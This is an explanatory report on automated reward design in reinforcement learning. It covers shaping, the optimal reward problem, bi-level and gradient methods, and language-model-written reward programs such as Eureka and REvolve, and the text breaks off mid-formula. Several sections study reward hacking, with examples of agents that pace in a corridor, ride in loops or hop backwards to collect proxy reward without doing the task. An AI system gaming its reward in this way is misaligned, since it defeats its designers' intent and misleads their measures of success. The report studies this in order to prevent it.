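# Automated Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning: Optimisation, Exploration and Inference

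## What a reward function does and why its design is being automated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and it is the main way designers tell the agent what they want. The same robot arm with the same training algorithm will learn to stack cubes or to knock them over, depending on which the function rewards. People have mostly written reward functions by hand. Since the early 2000s researchers have also built methods that learn them, search for them or adjust them during training, and since about 2023 many researchers have had large language models write them as code.

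### The agent, its environment and the return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function R, and a discount factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner is the training algorithm, together with its settings and the number of practice steps allowed. It takes a reward function as input and produces a policy.

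The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π), where the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy. Many algorithms use two quantities to do this. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

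A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, shows how reward, discounting and return are related. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to cell 4 receives the reward on its fourth move, discounted three times, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. Stepping back one cell along the way adds two moves and reduces the return to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Without discounting, every route that reached cell 4 would have the same return.

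### Two ways for a hand-written reward to fail

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is nonzero only at a rare event, in this case the agent's arrival in cell 4. This reward specifies the task exactly, but it doesn't help at the start of training, when the agent moves at random. Every run returns 0 until the agent first enters cell 4, so until then the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one action above another.

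With five cells this is a minor problem, since an agent moving at random reaches the goal after 20 moves on average. But the average grows with roughly the square of the distance, to about 10,000 moves for a goal 100 cells away, and it grows far faster where mistakes undo progress. If every wrong move sent the agent back to cell 0, much as dropping a cube ruins an attempt to stack it, a random agent would need about two million moves to reach a goal 20 cells away once. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from robotics, where a simple flag for task completion may match the designer's intent but still be too sparse for efficient training.

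The common remedy is a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback at most steps. Designers create one by adding helper terms to the original reward, a practice called shaping. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard simulated walking task whose hand-written reward combines bonuses for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort.

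The obvious way to help the agent along the corridor is to add a reward of 0.5 for each move right, on top of the 1 for arrival. The direct route now returns 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729, or about 2.45. But an agent that starts in cell 0 and moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever collects 0.5 on every second move, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, more than the direct route. The best policy under this reward is to walk to cell 3 and then move back and forth between cells 2 and 3, which is worth about 3.08. The agent never takes the last step to the goal, because arriving would end the rewards.

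Whether this happens depends on the size of the per-move reward, and the safe range is hard to guess. With γ = 0.9, the direct route stays best as long as that reward is below about 0.27. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers this limit to about 0.02, because an agent that discounts less puts more weight on an endless series of small rewards.

Real training runs have failed in the same way. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, repeatedly collecting the helper reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to helper rewards that are not derived from a potential, which is a function that gives each state a score.

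### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The corridor agent trained on a proxy reward, which gave 1 for arrival plus 0.5 for each move right. The true reward is the function that would express what the designer wants, which here is 1 for arrival and nothing else. In most real tasks, unlike this toy case, nobody has written down the true reward, and the designer can at best recognise good behaviour on seeing it. The designer judges a finished policy by its task score, such as the share of episodes that end in cell 4. Much of the literature calls this score fitness. The task score can also differ from the true reward. For example, an agent that always takes 200 moves to arrive has a perfect success rate but a true return of almost zero.

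Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The pacing agent does this, earning a proxy return of 3.08 but a true return of 0. Of the formal definitions researchers have proposed, two matter most. Under the first, which comes from Skalse and colleagues and is restated in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The corridor's proxy fails this test because switching from the direct route to shuttling between cells 0 and 1 raises the proxy return from 2.45 to 2.63 and lowers the true return from 0.729 to 0. The test is severe, since one such pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no learner would ever make the switch.

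Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a second definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict than the first. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on it. The definition starts from a reference policy and requires that the proxy and true reward correlate over the states and actions that policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the random walker in the corridor is the reference, its true return is about 0.27. The two rewards correlate positively along its path, since the only move that gives a true reward is a move right. The policy that maximises the proxy has a true return of 0, so this is hacking on the second definition as well. This definition is also closer to the practical worry that a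 proxy which looks sound on ordinary behaviour will stop tracking the true reward once a learner optimises it.

Rewards written by experts for public benchmarks have the same weakness. HumanoidBench is a suite of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, with a reward for each task written by the suite's developers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two hand-scripted policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both collected about as much of the official reward for walking or crawling as the high-scoring trained policies.

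### From trial and error to automation

A designer therefore has to choose between a reward that accurately represents the task and one that an agent can learn from. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work with large pretrained models, describes how each term added to make learning easier also adds another way for the reward to diverge from the task. The usual hand-written reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and the designer must pick a quantity, a sign and a weight for every term. Terms that are sensible on their own may still conflict, and the reliable way to find out is to train an agent with the combined reward.

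In practice, designers propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour, then revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that the field jokingly calls this process "graduate student descent". Each iteration requires a training run, and even expert designers make mistakes.

The older way to spare people this work was to learn the reward from data, either from expert demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. *RF-Agent* (2026) argues that such methods still need large amounts of expert data and produce rewards that are hard to interpret. It belongs to the newest family of methods and searches over reward code written by a language model. Automated rewards are judged against human-designed ones. *RDA* (2026), another language-model system, uses two for comparison: the benchmark's success signal, 1 or 0, as a lower bound,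 and the benchmark developers' dense reward, which stands for expert labour.

### What Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed

Automated reward design is older than language models, and a broad survey from just before the language-model work multiplied shows how varied it already was. For *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) searched several databases under the PRISMA 2020 guidelines, a standard protocol for systematic reviews, and selected 55 papers. They looked for studies in English from 1999 to 2024 that applied reward shaping in AI-based control systems and reported empirical results, but accepted four papers without such results because of their influence. Their listed search terms include "reward shaping", "reward engineering" and "reward design", but none for exploration bonuses,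 inverse reinforcement learning or preference learning. The survey covers all three, though probably with a thinner sample than for shaping.

The paper divides reward design into two activities. Reward engineering creates the reward function, and reward shaping then modifies it to speed up learning, ideally without changing which policy is best. A few pages later, however, the paper describes shaping as the most common name for reward design as a whole, and engineering as the broader set of techniques, which includes designing a reward from scratch or having another algorithm design it. Its catalogue of methods does not follow the division either. The seventeen headings include families of algorithms (policy gradient methods), mathematical devices (potential-based methods), single published methods (belief reward shaping) and a final "Other methods".

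Ibrahim and colleagues report that reward shaping speeds up learning, directs exploration where rewards are sparse, sometimes raises final performance, and can make policies more robust to noise and change. They also note that shaping takes time, requires domain knowledge, and is sensitive to parameters that need tuning, and that some methods need extra computation. They conclude that automated tuning relieves part of this burden, and they call for more evaluation in real-world applications and more study of human feedback.

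The evidence for the drawbacks is stronger than the evidence for the benefits, because the same drawbacks recur across methods that otherwise have little in common. The evidence for the benefits comes mostly from individual papers, each comparing its own method with baselines in its own environments, some as small as a two-dimensional maze. These comparisons are decent evidence that a method can work in some settings, but they give little help in choosing between methods.

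### Three views of the task

Seventeen headings are hard to reason with, so this report groups most of the methods into three categories based on how they define the problem of reward design. Ibrahim and colleagues do not use these categories, which are this report's interpretation of their catalogue.

Optimisation adjusts the reward function so that the policy trained with it gets the highest possible task score. This requires a task score that a program can compute for any policy, and enough computing power to train many policies or to work out how a small change in the reward would change the result.

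Exploration methods are used when the agent has not yet found the states that matter, or when nobody yet knows which of several candidate rewards trains it best. These methods reward or manage the search for that missing information. They need a measure of novelty or uncertainty, and a task reward or task score that the search is meant to improve.

Inference methods assume that a true reward exists, at least in the designer's mind, and treat what people do, choose or write as evidence about it. They also need a model of how a person with given wishes would produce that evidence.

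In the corridor, an optimisation method would train one agent with a reward of 0.5 per move right and another with 0.2, then keep 0.2 because that agent reaches the goal. An exploration method would reward the agent for entering cells it has seldom visited, and the reward for each cell would shrink with each visit. An inference method would start from a demonstration of a person walking from cell 0 to cell 4 and look for a reward that makes that walk the best one. Both a reward for arrival alone and a reward for arrival plus 0.2 per move right fit this description, so the demonstration is not enough to determine which is correct.

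Several of the survey's entries fall into place under these views with no forcing.

| Entry in the survey | Heading there | What the method does | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for reward design | Policy gradient methods | Adjusts the reward's parameters by gradient ascent on the designer's objective | Optimisation |
| Bi-level optimisation of parameterised reward shaping | A heading of its own | Learns a weight for each helper payment, judged by the original reward | Optimisation |
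| Hash-based counts | Exploration strategies | Converts states to short codes and pays more for codes that have come up seldom | Exploration |
| Variational information maximizing exploration | Exploration strategies | Pays for information gained about how the environment behaves | Exploration |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Inverse reward design | Finds a reward that explains an expert's behaviour | Inference |
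| Preference-based methods | Reward shaping via human feedback | Fit a reward function to human judgments | Inference |

Other entries are harder to classify. One method under "Exploration strategies", reward uncertainty for exploration, trains several reward models on human preferences and rewards the agent for reaching states where the models disagree, so it combines inference and exploration. Meta-Reward-Net appears under human feedback because it learns from preferences, but it trains reward and policy in two nested loops, as an optimisation method would. The heading "Inverse reward design" covers both inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and inverse reward design proper, which infers the true reward from the proxy reward a designer wrote and the environment it was written for.

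The potential-based methods, which take up several headings, mostly address the separate question of whether an added reward can change which policy is best. A few entries hardly concern reward design. The section on policy parameterisation compares simple policies with neural networks. Another entry describes a method that adds human demonstrations to the agent's stored experience, and its appeal, according to the survey, is that it makes intricate shaping unnecessary.

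### Other ways to divide the field

Later surveys organise the field differently. Yu and colleagues classify work by where the reward comes from (people or AI models), what drives the agent (an external task or intrinsic motivation such as curiosity) and what kind of feedback the reward model learns from (demonstrations, goals or preferences). Their intrinsic motivation category corresponds closely to exploration, and learning from demonstrations and preferences is the same as inference.

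*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes reward programs, multimodal feedback (such as a vision model's rating of images) and optimisation driven by feedback from trained policies. It applies five levels of trust to each of these. The first four are that a reward has the right format, runs without error, matches the meaning of the task, and produces the intended behaviour in a trained agent. The fifth, structural assurance, covers guarantees such as a proof that the best policy stays the same. The scale is useful for any of the three views, since a reward program that runs has passed only the second level.

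Surveys of language models trained by reinforcement learning classify rewards in their own ways. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts learned rewards by the reward model's architecture, by whether it scores only the final outcome or also the intermediate steps, and by what a step's score represents. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) divides rewards first by their source and advises designers to start from the strongest check the task offers, such as a compiler or a set of tests.

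The doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) distinguishes teacher-driven design, in which an expert who already knows the best policy devises rewards to speed up the agent's learning, from agent-driven design, in which the agent devises its own. Devidze judges both by three properties: invariance (the best behaviour stays the same), interpretability, and informativeness (how much the reward speeds up learning). Teacher-driven design assumes that the teacher already knows what the task requires, so its only purpose is to help the agent learn faster.

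## Reward design as optimisation: finding the reward that trains the best agent

A designer gives an agent a reward function only to produce behaviour, so the right reward is whichever makes a given learner score highest on the task. It does not have to describe the task, and it may even rank outcomes differently from the designer. A perfect learner would not need a separate reward, because the designer could reward it directly for doing the task. But real learners have limited practice time, plan only so far ahead and work from mistaken models of their surroundings. Each of these limits affects the behaviour a reward produces, and the designer can choose a reward with them in mind.

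### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this view precise. They wrote for cognitive scientists and started from evolution: natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet animals also find play and exploration rewarding. Their definition needs an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F, which plays the part of the task score. F gives a number to h, the agent's whole history of acting and learning. The optimal reward is then

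R* = the candidate R that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the history the agent produces while it learns from R,

and the expectation averages over environments and chance. One search sits inside another here. The agent looks for a policy that earns a high return under R, and the designer looks for the R whose agents achieve high fitness. Because F covers the whole lifetime, a reward gets credit for fast learning as well as for a good final policy. Much later work scores only the trained policy, which changes the measure but leaves the two searches in place.

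Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, that if the task's own reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward does at least as well as that reward for any agent. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help find R*. A designer who estimates each candidate's score from a few runs may still choose a reward that does worse than the task's own, because the top estimate among thousands will be partly due to luck.

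### The hungry and thirsty agent

In their main demonstration, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a walled six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between simulated lifetimes. Fitness rose by one on each step when the agent was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for one step. Drinking did not increase fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. The agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, and lived for 75,000 steps.

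The candidate rewards assigned one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 of them, choosing the best learning and exploration rates separately for each. This was the winner:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious reward, a positive value for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Many candidates beat the best reward that distinguished only between fed and hungry. All of them penalised thirst, and the best results came from a penalty of 0.04, the difference between the two values in the table's top row. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but the agent then ate too rarely.

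Water is useful in this world only because it makes eating possible. A Q-learner can discover this without the thirst penalty, but it has to propagate the value of food back step by step along the path to the water. The thirst penalty makes much of that propagation unnecessary. It encodes the fact that water helps, which is true in every lifetime, while the agent still has to learn where the water is.

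A second experiment used boxes that held food only while closed, so the agent had to open one and eat on the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised being hungry slightly less when a box was half-open. Agents trained on it opened boxes throughout the first half, so they had already learned to do so when food appeared. Agents trained on the best reward that depended only on whether they were fed or hungry had to start learning then.

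### Why a limited agent can need a different reward

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor plans two moves ahead at every step and takes the first move of the best plan, instead of learning a policy. The true reward is 1 for entering cell 4, so every two-move plan from cell 0 earns zero reward and the agent has no reason to prefer right to left.

The designer now adds a reward of 0.1 times the cell number for entering cells 0 to 3. From cell 0, two moves right are worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and no other plan is worth more than 0.1. The agent moves right, and by the same calculation keeps doing so until it reaches cell 3. Entering cell 4 from there is worth 1, while stepping back and returning is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47, so the agent enters cell 4.

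A far-sighted agent with the same reward never finishes. From cell 3, moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever is worth 0.47 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.47, while finishing is worth 1. One extra move of foresight is enough to cause this. An agent that plans three moves ahead can step back, return and then finish for 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.81 = 1.28, more than the 1 for finishing immediately. So it steps back, returns to cell 3, makes the same calculation and steps back again.

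The reward that helps one agent succeed therefore makes another fail, although the task is the same. A careful designer could avoid this problem here, because any reward below about 0.04 times the cell number brings all of these agents to the goal. Under some other limits, no single reward works for every agent.

In an example from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), an agent hunted worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. It could detect a worm only from the same cell, and each new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learned a model and planned with it, but the model wrongly treated the current observation as the full state, so it predicted worms wherever the agent had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent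 that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward gave most of its weight to actions the agent had not taken recently and a small weight to eating. With this reward, the agent ate 408.7 worms.

More training would not have closed that gap, because the form of the model caused it. Singh and colleagues argue that this agent needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour, which rules out any shaping term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

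An agent can also be limited by time. In an experiment by Sorg, an agent could eat worms worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid uneaten and trade it for a fish worth 1. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, which were too short for the agent to benefit from learning to fish, the best reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. From 26,000 steps, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. Agents given the best version of the designer's own reward did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

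These cases fit a general argument in Sorg's thesis, which compares the best agent that fits the designer's computing budget with the best agent possible. The best possible agent already does as well on the task reward as anything can, so only the limited agent can benefit from a redesigned reward. To test this, Sorg let the bird see the worm and varied how many moves ahead it planned. Adding a bonus for actions not recently taken helped at intermediate depths. When the bird planned eight or more moves ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no reward beat the designer's own.

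### From exhaustive search to gradient ascent

Trying every candidate works for a reward with four entries, but seven entries with ten possible values each give ten million candidates, and each candidate needs many simulated lifetimes. Evolutionary search was an early alternative. In 2008 Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for shaping rewards together with the settings of the learning algorithm. According to Sorg, Niekum and colleagues applied genetic programming to the optimal reward problem in 2010. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, here reward functions, scores each one by the agent it trains, and creates the next generation by altering and recombining the best. It can produce a formula that nobody listed in advance, but it uses only the final scores and no knowledge of how a change in the reward would change the agent's behaviour.

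Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used that knowledge in an algorithm they called policy gradient for reward design. At each step, the agent uses its model and the current reward to plan a fixed number of moves ahead and score every action. It then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. The agent stores no policy, but changing the reward's parameters, φ, changes the scores and hence the behaviour, so φ can play the role that a policy's parameters play in ordinary policy-gradient learning.

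To adjust φ, the algorithm works out how each parameter would have changed the probability of the action just taken. It adds this to a running sum, z, in which older actions fade. When the task reward r arrives, the update is

φ ← φ + α · r · z,

where α is the step size. The hard part is tracing the effect of φ through the planning, and here the calculation closely resembles planning itself. Take the two-move planner in cell 0, with payments w₁ and w₂ for entering cells 1 and 2. If its best plan after a move right is to continue right, the score for "right" is w₁ + 0.9w₂. Raising w₁ by one unit raises the score by 1, and raising w₂ by one unit raises it by 0.9. But the agent could also stay put and move right afterwards, so w₁ adds 0.9 to the score for "left" too. Most of the credit for choosing right therefore goes to w₂.

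Sorg and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the parameters settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum. They tested the algorithm in four settings, comparing agents that adapted the reward with agents that did not:

- The bird could see the worm and learned a correct model. Adaptation helped at every planning depth below six moves, the point at which the agent could always plan as far as the food.
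- The bird had a fixed model without the internal walls. With a separate reward entry for every pair of observation and action, agents of all depths still reached the best possible return, but learning took more than ten times as long.
- The worm was hidden. Planning hurt the agents that kept the task reward, because their model was wrong, while agents that both planned and adapted the reward did best.
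- The task was to swing up a two-jointed arm, with too many states for full planning. The agent that planned six moves ahead and adapted its reward did better than one that adapted the reward without planning.

The result with the missing walls is supported by a theorem that a large enough reward table can make up for any error in the model. It also shows how far the optimisation view departs from the ordinary idea of a reward. With no planning, the "reward" is just a table of action scores, and the algorithm reduces to an existing method for learning policies.

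### Learning a bonus while the policy learns

Most agents in use today learn their policies by practice, which means that the reward acts on behaviour through a series of training updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the gradient approach to such agents. Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and a second network, with parameters φ, that produces a bonus. The two have different objectives:

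- θ moves to increase the expected return from the task reward plus the bonus.
- φ moves to increase the expected return from the task reward alone, as earned by the updated policy.

Let θ′ be the policy's parameters after an update. The bonus affects the task return only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

change in task return per unit of φ = (change in task return per unit of θ′) × (change in θ′ per unit of φ).

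A choice between two actions is small enough to work by hand. Action A has a task reward of 1 and action B a task reward of 0. The policy picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ = 0 makes this 50/50. A bonus b, which starts at 0, goes to action A. The expected reward with the bonus is p(1 + b), and its slope in θ is p(1 − p)(1 + b), which is 0.25(1 + b). With step size 1, the policy's new parameter is

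θ′ = 0.25(1 + b).

Each unit of b therefore adds 0.25 to θ′. At b = 0, θ′ is 0.25 and the chance of picking A rises to 0.56. The task return of this new policy has a slope of 0.56 × 0.44, about 0.25, in θ′. The gradient of the task return with respect to b is the product of these two slopes, about 0.06, so with step size 1 again, b goes from 0 to 0.06. At the next policy update the chance of A becomes 0.625, compared with 0.622 without the bonus. A bonus on action B would have had a gradient of −0.06, so the same rule would have made it negative.

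The bonus in this example only multiplies the policy's update by 1 + b, as a larger step size would, so differences in tuning matter when interpreting the experiments. Zheng and colleagues trained agents on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game, and compared them with the same learner without the bonus network and with a learner that got a constant bonus for staying alive. They repeated the comparisons on simulated robots with another standard learner. The learned bonus helped on most tasks but not all. The Atari results used the best of 24 combinations of two settings that the plain learner does not have, while the plain learner kept its published settings. Some of the advantage may be due to that extra tuning.

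### Learning how far to trust a helper reward

Designers often have a helper reward in mind already and don't know how much weight to give it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, took the helper f as given and learned a weight z for every state and action. Their method, BiPaRS, is a bi-level optimisation, meaning that the solution of one problem is an ingredient of another:

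- Upper level: choose φ to maximise the expected total of r(s, a) under the policy θ*(φ).
- Lower level: θ*(φ) is the policy that maximises the expected total of r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) · f(s, a).

Here r is the task reward. The weights can be negative, so the method can reverse a helper as well as silence it.

Solving the lower problem after every change to φ would be far too slow, so Hu and colleagues alternate between the levels and offer three ways to approximate how the weights affect the policy. "Explicit mapping" feeds the weights into the policy network as an extra input, so that differentiating the network gives their effect on behaviour. "Meta-gradient learning" traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, much as Zheng and colleagues do. "Incremental meta-gradient learning" also carries forward the effects of all earlier updates. This is more accurate, but it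 needs a matrix with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each weight parameter. For two networks of 10,000 parameters each, the matrix would have 100 million entries.

The first test was balancing a pole on a cart. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and the helper added 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the tilt. Further tests used simulated robots, and a last group deliberately used harmful helpers. The method learned weights that made use of the good helpers and reduced the influence of the bad ones, and in some tests the weights made a harmful helper useful. For instance, a negative weight turns a reward for pushing the wrong way into a penalty. This is good evidence that the method can correct a poor helper when the task reward provides enough information. In the pole task, every failed episode ends with a −1, so the upper level gets information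 from the start.

### The costs of differentiating through learning

In the corridor, the upper level has no such help because the task reward is sparse. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the estimated effect of any bonus on the task return is 0, so the gradient provides no evidence that a bonus for moving right would help. A learned bonus can speed up learning for an agent that succeeds occasionally, but it is of little use to one that has never succeeded.

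Even after the agent has succeeded, a gradient through one policy update measures only how the bonus changes the next policy. A bonus that slows the agent at first but helps it a thousand updates later will therefore look harmful. Tracking more updates lengthens this horizon but takes more memory, as in the incremental version of BiPaRS.

The estimates are noisy too. To save data, Zheng and colleagues use the same episode for both factors of the chain rule. In the two-action example, a single sampled choice would give a gradient of about 0.24 if the agent picked A and 0 if it picked B. The average of these is 0.12, twice the true value, because both factors come from the same sample. Large batches reduce both problems, but they require more experience to adjust the reward each time.

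Finally, a gradient can tune the numbers in a reward but cannot add a term that the designer left out. The foraging experiments by Sorg and colleagues show the trade-off in using a compact reward. Agents that planned three to five moves ahead reached the best return sooner with a reward based on how recently they had visited each place than with the full reward table. Agents that planned less than three moves ahead reached the best return only with the full table.

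### Correcting a misleading helper

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, addressed the short horizon and the misleading helper together. One form of their reward is

r_φ = f_φ₁ + φ₂ · (task reward) + φ₃ · (helper reward),

where f_φ₁ is a further learned function of state and action. The upper level judges φ by the task return of the policy that training finally produces. If the helper leads training astray, the optimisation can set φ₃ to 0.

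The upper level also adjusts the learner's discount factor γ and slightly penalises high values. The penalty helps to choose between settings of φ, since many can lead to equally good policies, including the one that always ignores the helper. A learner with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards, so it will do well only if the reward is informative at once. The penalty therefore favours rewards that give prompt and useful feedback.

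Lowering either the helper reward's weight or the discount factor γ can fix the corridor example, where a reward of 0.5 for each move right keeps the agent moving back and forth. Halving the weight cuts this reward to 0.25, just under the limit of 0.27 below which the direct route is best. Alternatively, the weight can stay at 1 while γ drops to 0.5. Finishing from cell 3 is then worth 1.5, while stepping back first is worth at most 0.63.

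Gupta and colleagues use implicit gradients to look beyond the next update. They assume that training has converged, so that the average policy update is zero, and calculate how the policy would have to shift to keep it at zero after a small change in φ. This avoids storing the history of training, but it depends on convergence, which real training may not reach, and on second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. In tests from small problems to high-dimensional control, with both good and bad helpers, the method consistently found high-performing policies. The results extend Hu and colleagues' findings on harmful helpers, but both methods require a task reward that reliably measures what the designer wants.

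### What recent work has kept

Research on bi-level reward design is still active, though mostly in optimisation theory. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states reward shaping in the same two levels and seeks to solve such problems without using the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). It applies the approach to fine-tuning language models. It also states that policies that are equally good under the shaped reward must be equally good at the task. Otherwise, the shaped reward's score depends on which of those policies the learner finds.

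*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists the extra level of optimisation as a drawback of the methods of Hu and Gupta. It also describes a design in which a second agent observes the first agent's behaviour and supplies the helper reward. The second agent learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to give rewards that raise the first agent's task return. This design still has two levels of optimisation, but it does not require differentiating through the first agent's training.

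Eureka has a language model write reward code and revise it after training. The language-model systems that followed it have dropped the gradient and the fixed reward family but kept the outer search of Singh, Lewis and Barto. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* fits 14 published methods into the same trial-and-error loop that human designers follow. The methods with access to the benchmark score use it much as the 2009 experiments used fitness. The biggest change is that they can try far fewer candidates. Singh and colleagues could try 3,240 rewards on a small grid, whereas a full-budget search in the benchmark's development experiments trained 40 policies.

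## Optimisation by searching over reward programs written by language models

A search limited to 40 training runs needs good candidates from the start, and language models can supply them. A model trained on large amounts of text and code already associates picking up a cube with first moving the gripper towards it. It can express this as a reward program, usually a short Python function that takes the environment's state and returns a number. Unlike a gradient method, a language model can add a new term as easily as it changes a weight.

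### One round of the search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark for these systems, and illustrates the loop with a run of Eureka, the best known of them, in which a simulated robot arm must learn to press a button. The language model receives a task description and the environment's source code, without the benchmark's own reward, and writes eight reward programs. The system checks that the programs run, and all eight do. It then trains a policy under each program for a million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm, and measures how often each policy presses the button. The policy trained under the best program, A, succeeds 89% of the time, while the one trained under the worst, H, never succeeds.

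Eureka keeps A and drops the other seven. The next prompt contains A's code and a summary of its training, called reward reflection. A is the sum of several terms, including "reach", "press" and "center", and the summary lists the value of each at intervals during training. If "reach" rose early and levelled off while "press" stayed near zero, the policy would have learned to hover by the button, and the obvious revision would be to strengthen "press". The success rate alone would not show this. The model uses the summary to write revised versions of A, and the cycle repeats.

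### What Eureka achieved

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) ran this loop with GPT-4 on 29 tasks and ten kinds of simulated robot. Each search had five rounds of 16 programs, and each task had five searches, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task. Large batches protect against faulty code. If each program independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 in a batch would crash is 1 in 65,536.

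Eureka's rewards beat the dense rewards written by the benchmarks' developers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, so the result does not depend on one lucky run during the search. They also used learner settings tuned for the human rewards, which if anything favoured those rewards. But Eureka could select rewards directly on the score used for the comparison. The human rewards may also be a weak baseline, since 89% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in a survey that Ma and colleagues cite said their own rewards were suboptimal.

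Text2Reward, another system from 2023, gives the language model a hand-written Python outline of the environment instead of the source code. It returns error messages to the model until the program runs. In its interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types corrections. Text2Reward writes one reward per round, so it depends more on good feedback and less on sampling a good program by chance.

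### Keeping more than the winner

Eureka's greedy rule can discard an excellent reward term because the other terms in its program are bad. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) instead keeps a population of reward programs, divided into groups called islands. To create a new program, it picks an island and then one or two parents from it, favouring high scores in both choices. The language model either changes one term of a single parent (mutation) or combines the best terms of two (crossover). The new program joins the island if it scores at least the island's average, and programs occasionally migrate between islands.

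Hazra and colleagues also replaced the task score with human judgment. People watched pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of trained policies, chose the better one and ticked boxes for what they liked and what needed work. The Elo system converted these choices into scores. Hazra and colleagues argue that a search like Eureka's needs a good measure of success, and anyone who could write one could just as easily write a good reward. This is persuasive for driving, one of their test tasks, where good behaviour is hard to define. It is much weaker for pressing a button, where success is a one-line check that makes a poor reward only because it is sparse. Agents trained with REvolve's rewards did better than those trained with Eureka's. Most later comparisons use an automatic version of REvolve that ranks rewards by the task score.

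*RF-Agent* stores past rewards in a tree, in which each node is a reward and its children are revisions of it. To decide which branch to extend, the system moves down the tree, choosing at each step the child with the highest value of

Q + λ · (√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v).

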